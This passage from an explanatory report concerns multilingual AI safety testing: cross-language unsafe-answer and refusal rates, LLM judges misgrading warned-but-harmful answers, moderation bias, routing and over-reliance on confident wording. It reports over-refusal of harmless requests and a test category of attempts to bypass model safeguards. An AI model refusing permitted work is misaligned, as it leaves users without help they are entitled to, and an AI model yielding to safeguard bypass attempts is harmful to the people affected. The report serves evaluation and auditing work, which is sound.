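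The ranking of languages by safety also changed between models. Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English and twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Korean, while Opus 4.6 was least safe in English. A developer therefore can't assume that an audit of one model still holds for the next, or that a model is safest in English.

Both sets of requests are now too easy to reveal much. Anthropic wrote a harder version with 140,000 prompts, in which the harmless requests come with elaborate justifications or academic framing. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harder harmless requests, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary ones in English. Differences between languages could grow just as sharply on the harder prompts, but Anthropic ran them only in English.

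In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered the same seven languages but gave only pooled rates for these tests. Fable 5.1 answered 5.33% of harmful requests unsafely when programmers used it without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 0.47% on Anthropic's website, where it has one. Anthropic notes that it grades strictly and that many of the unsafe responses discouraged the harmful activity but included too much practical detail.

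A breakdown by language would be more informative for a pooled failure rate of 5.33% than it was for Opus 4.6's rate of 0.36%. If the model failed on 4% of requests in six languages and 13.3% in the seventh, the pooled rate would be 5.33%. The pooled figures also don't show whether the system prompt helps as much in Hindi as in English.

### Ten languages with human reviewers

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices have tested a wider range of languages and had people check the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean,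 Malay, Persian, Swahili and Telugu.

The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and reviewers in the participating institutes then judged the answers too. The reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The researchers don't reveal which model is which. The rate of acceptable answers was slightly lower in most languages than in English, and in every language it was within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate.

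The gap depended on the kind of harm. Both models did worst on attempts to bypass safeguards, where at least one scored about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 points, so the choice of model can matter more than the language.

The judge disagreed with the reviewers much more in some languages than in others:

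| Language | Answers on which judge and reviewers disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 10.6% |
| Persian | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

This order has little to do with how much text is available in each language. Japanese has far more text than Swahili, yet the judge did much worse in Japanese. A developer who checked the judge only in low-resource languages would have missed the largest error.

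Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of its warnings, but the reviewer felt that the level of detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Fable 5.1's failures have a similar form, so human or automated graders must recognise the pattern equally well in all seven languages.

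This kind of error makes a model look safer than it is, so it doesn't average out over a large test. If all the Japanese disagreements were of this kind, the judge would overstate the acceptance rate by 18.9 points, which is more than the gap between English and any other language. Some disagreements surely went the other way, so the actual overstatement is probably smaller.

The reviewers' judgments are also imperfect. Most languages had only a few reviewers, with limited cross-checking, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Part of the Japanese figure may come from a stricter reading of the guidelines in Japan. The Cantonese reviewers judged prompts translated for Hong Kong by the laws and norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts meaningless.

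The low Cantonese figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because that test used only some of the prompts and left out the attempts to get around safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in the other languages. Even so, the Cantonese reviewers considered the judge the most problematic part of the exercise. They found that it accepted encouragement of harmful ideas if it came without detailed steps, and that it ignored regional context.

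In French, Japanese, Korean and Persian, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness norms. A reward model that learned to recognise refusals from English pairs might miss an indirect one, though the exercise didn't test this. In Telugu, Persian and Swahili, more answers were incoherent or made up. One reply to a Telugu question about a person in Yokohama drifted into English and ended up discussing the actress Reese Witherspoon. Such an answer does no obvious harm, but it shouldn't count as evidence of good safety training.

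The tested models are old by now, since the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) dates the exercise to February 2025 at the latest. The method is less outdated than the results. The acceptance rates are weak evidence about current assistants, and a newer judge might make fewer mistakes.

### Moderation

Platforms also use automatic scores to decide which posts to remove, so a language offset in those scores affects users directly. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) tested Perspective API, the Google toxicity detector that Li and colleagues used. With the same threshold for both languages, a platform would have moderated German text about four times as often as its English translation. This result is for the 2023 version of the service and for German, a well-resourced language.

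The offset behind such a result needn't be very large. Moderation thresholds are usually set so that only a small share of posts exceed them, and a shift in scores has a greater proportional effect there than near the middle. If scores follow a bell curve and a platform removes 2% of English posts, an offset of 0.65 standard deviations would raise the share to 8% in another language. The same offset would raise an acceptance rate of 50% only to 74%. The researchers measured the gaps in acceptance rates described earlier with thresholds at the median, so the same offsets could produce much larger ratios in moderation.

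An offset in Perspective API's scores matters less when researchers compare the same model's outputs in one language before and after training, as Li and colleagues did, because it raises both scores. It matters more in comparisons between languages, where a model may appear more toxic in German only because the detector gives German text higher scores than equally toxic text in other languages.

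### Which languages get the larger model

To save money, a developer can let a small model answer first and pass a query to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is low. If the small model is overconfident in Bengali, Bengali speakers will get its mistakes more often. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of models. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones had 3 to 4 billion. The multiple-choice questions covered reading comprehension, topic classification, and knowledge and reasoning.

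Confidence is the difference in probability between the small model's two most probable options. One policy pooled the queries from all four languages and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model. Another sent the half with the lowest confidence within each language. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of task and model pair.

| Language | Share sent to the larger model when pooled | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, equal quotas |
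| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bengali | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English lost the most from pooling because the small models were more confident in English. English users still got the most accurate answers by a wide margin, although Hossen and colleagues describe English as bearing the burden. A router should give more help to languages in which the small model does worse.

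However, the averages hide gaps of up to 30 points between the languages for which the larger model was used most and least. It was used least for Bengali in three of the nine combinations. Equal quotas remove this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But they lowered accuracy in the worst-performing language in five combinations and raised it in only one, so a developer who mainly wants to protect that language has little reason to adopt them.

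The small models' confidence was nearly useless on knowledge and reasoning, and equal quotas can't fix that. The AUROC for using low confidence to identify errors the larger model could correct was only 0.51, compared with 0.61 on reading comprehension and 0.71 on topic classification. Even among the most confident fifth of answers, 63% to 86% were wrong. These are very small models, though, and Hossen and colleagues simulated the routing from stored answers, so the effect on users of commercial assistants is unknown.

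### Who relies on a confident answer

A well-calibrated model can still mislead people who read its wording as more or less certain than its probabilities imply. To examine this, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese and to include an expression of certainty or doubt. Native or advanced speakers rated how strong these expressions were.

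They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Testing the same people in both languages keeps differences between groups from distorting the comparison.

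The table shows the results for confident wording. The last column is the product of the other two, which gives the chance that a confidently worded answer from GPT-4o is wrong and the user relies on it.

| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Wrong and relied on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
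| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower in French, German and Japanese than in English, and the share of its confident answers that were wrong was 4 to 5 points higher. The error rate therefore rose about as much among its confident answers as among all its answers. Similarly, decision models using a threshold set for 95% accuracy in English let through more errors in every other language.

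The risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times that in English, but only for confidently worded answers, which are less common in Japanese. GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers, so at most 41% were confident, compared with 42% in English and 53% in German. About 3% of all answers in English were confident, wrong and likely to be relied on, compared with about 5% in German and no more than 5% in Japanese.

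Hedging protects Japanese users less than those numbers suggest, because participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often use "I think" out of politeness, so it is a weaker sign of doubt. A developer who tuned an assistant's wording on English speakers and translated it faithfully would give Japanese users too weak a warning.

Participants relied even more on plain answers with no such expression, which is how assistants usually answer unless prompted otherwise. The experiment used 2024 models and only well-resourced languages. The models hedged so rarely in Mandarin that Rathi and colleagues left that language out of the second step.

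Preference training may contribute to the confident wording. Rathi and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that raters prefer answers that sound certain. If so, a reward model trained on English ratings could carry that preference into other languages, as seems to happen with the preference for length. Nobody has shown this directly. A simple test would be to score the same Japanese answer with and without a hedge, using one reward model trained on English ratings and another trained on Japanese ratings.

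### What developers publish

Developers usually test knowledge in many more languages than they test safety. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's safety in seven languages and its knowledge in 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages, and 93.0% on a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. These scores are high, but one bad result barely changes an average over 42 languages. If the model scored 80% in Yoruba and 94.3% in all the others, the average would still be 94.0%. A model that can answer exam questions in Igbo also won't necessarily refuse a harmful request in Igbo, as the training studies in low-resource languages suggest.

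California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic lists among the rules that apply to it, requires developers of the most capable models to publish the languages a model supports, but not test results for each language. Anthropic states that Claude is multilingual and usually replies in the user's language, and that "output quality varies by language".

Official and industry guidance goes further but isn't binding. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, testing several judge models and judge prompts, sending borderline cases to people, and repeating every test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises similar concerns about the most dangerous uses, such as chemical and biological weapons, in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). It warns that safety training can weaken in other languages, particularly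 low-resource ones, and cites disagreements between judge models and reviewers in the institutes' Japanese and Telugu tests.

### What a sound check would contain

A useful check before release would cover each language the developer claims to support and report failures on both harmful and harmless requests. If the check included only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything in Hindi would score well. Speakers of each language should write or adapt some of the prompts and review a sample of the answers.

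The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. The estimates below are per language and use standard formulas. Those for comparing two languages are based on an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Purpose | Approximate number needed |
| --- | --- |
| Detect a fall in acceptable answers from 85% to 75% | 250 prompts |
| Detect a rise in refusals from 0.37% to 1.09%, as between English and Arabic in Opus 4.6 | 2,200 prompts |
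| Estimate a judge's disagreement with people to within 5 points, if it is near 19% | 240 reviewed answers |
| Show that under 1% of the answers a judge accepts are unsafe | 300 reviewed answers, none of them unsafe |
| Set a separate confidence threshold | 200 to 500 labelled answers, as in the study of decision models |

The institutes often used 100 prompts per category, which is enough to find large failures but leaves a margin of error of about 8 points at an acceptance rate of 80%. Using the same prompts in every language makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but those prompts then have the limitations of translated text.

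Reviewers should spend most of their time on answers that the judge accepted, because its most common error is accepting answers it should have rejected. If they reviewed a random sample of all answers, they would mostly confirm verdicts on easy cases. A second judge from a different model family can help them choose which answers to review. Few researchers combine judges in this way. Of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, only one combined the verdicts of several judges.

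### English-first training or native data

A developer could reasonably train mainly on English preferences and then spot-check in other languages. English has the most preference data and often the best, and in several experiments reward models trained on it matched or outperformed ones trained on translations. In the seven languages Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6, error rates on plain requests differed by less than one point. Collecting good preferences in a hundred languages would be slow and expensive, and for many of them better pretraining data would help more.

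The argument for native data is strongest where English-first training has failed. Reward models that worked in Hindi were close to chance at telling good answers from bad in Bodo and Santali, and no amount of English data is likely to fix that. Native judgments also matter where people in different places want different things. English raters can't judge how a Japanese user will read a hedge or whether a refusal in Persian is rude.

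Much of the disagreement is about whether spot checks would catch the failures. The institutes' results suggest that they often wouldn't if an unchecked LLM judge does the grading, because the judge's largest error was in Japanese, where few developers would think to look. Checks in seven major languages also reveal little about Telugu or Swahili.

Developers don't have to follow the same language policy for training and testing, however. The evidence for training on English is much better than the evidence for testing mainly in English, and the same amount of native speakers' time covers more languages in testing. If two native speakers per language each reviewed 300 answers in all 42 languages of Anthropic's knowledge test, they would make about 25,000 judgments. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3 took about as many judgments to cover only 13 languages. A developer with a limited budget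 would do better to audit many languages first, then collect native speakers' preferences in the languages where the audit finds problems.
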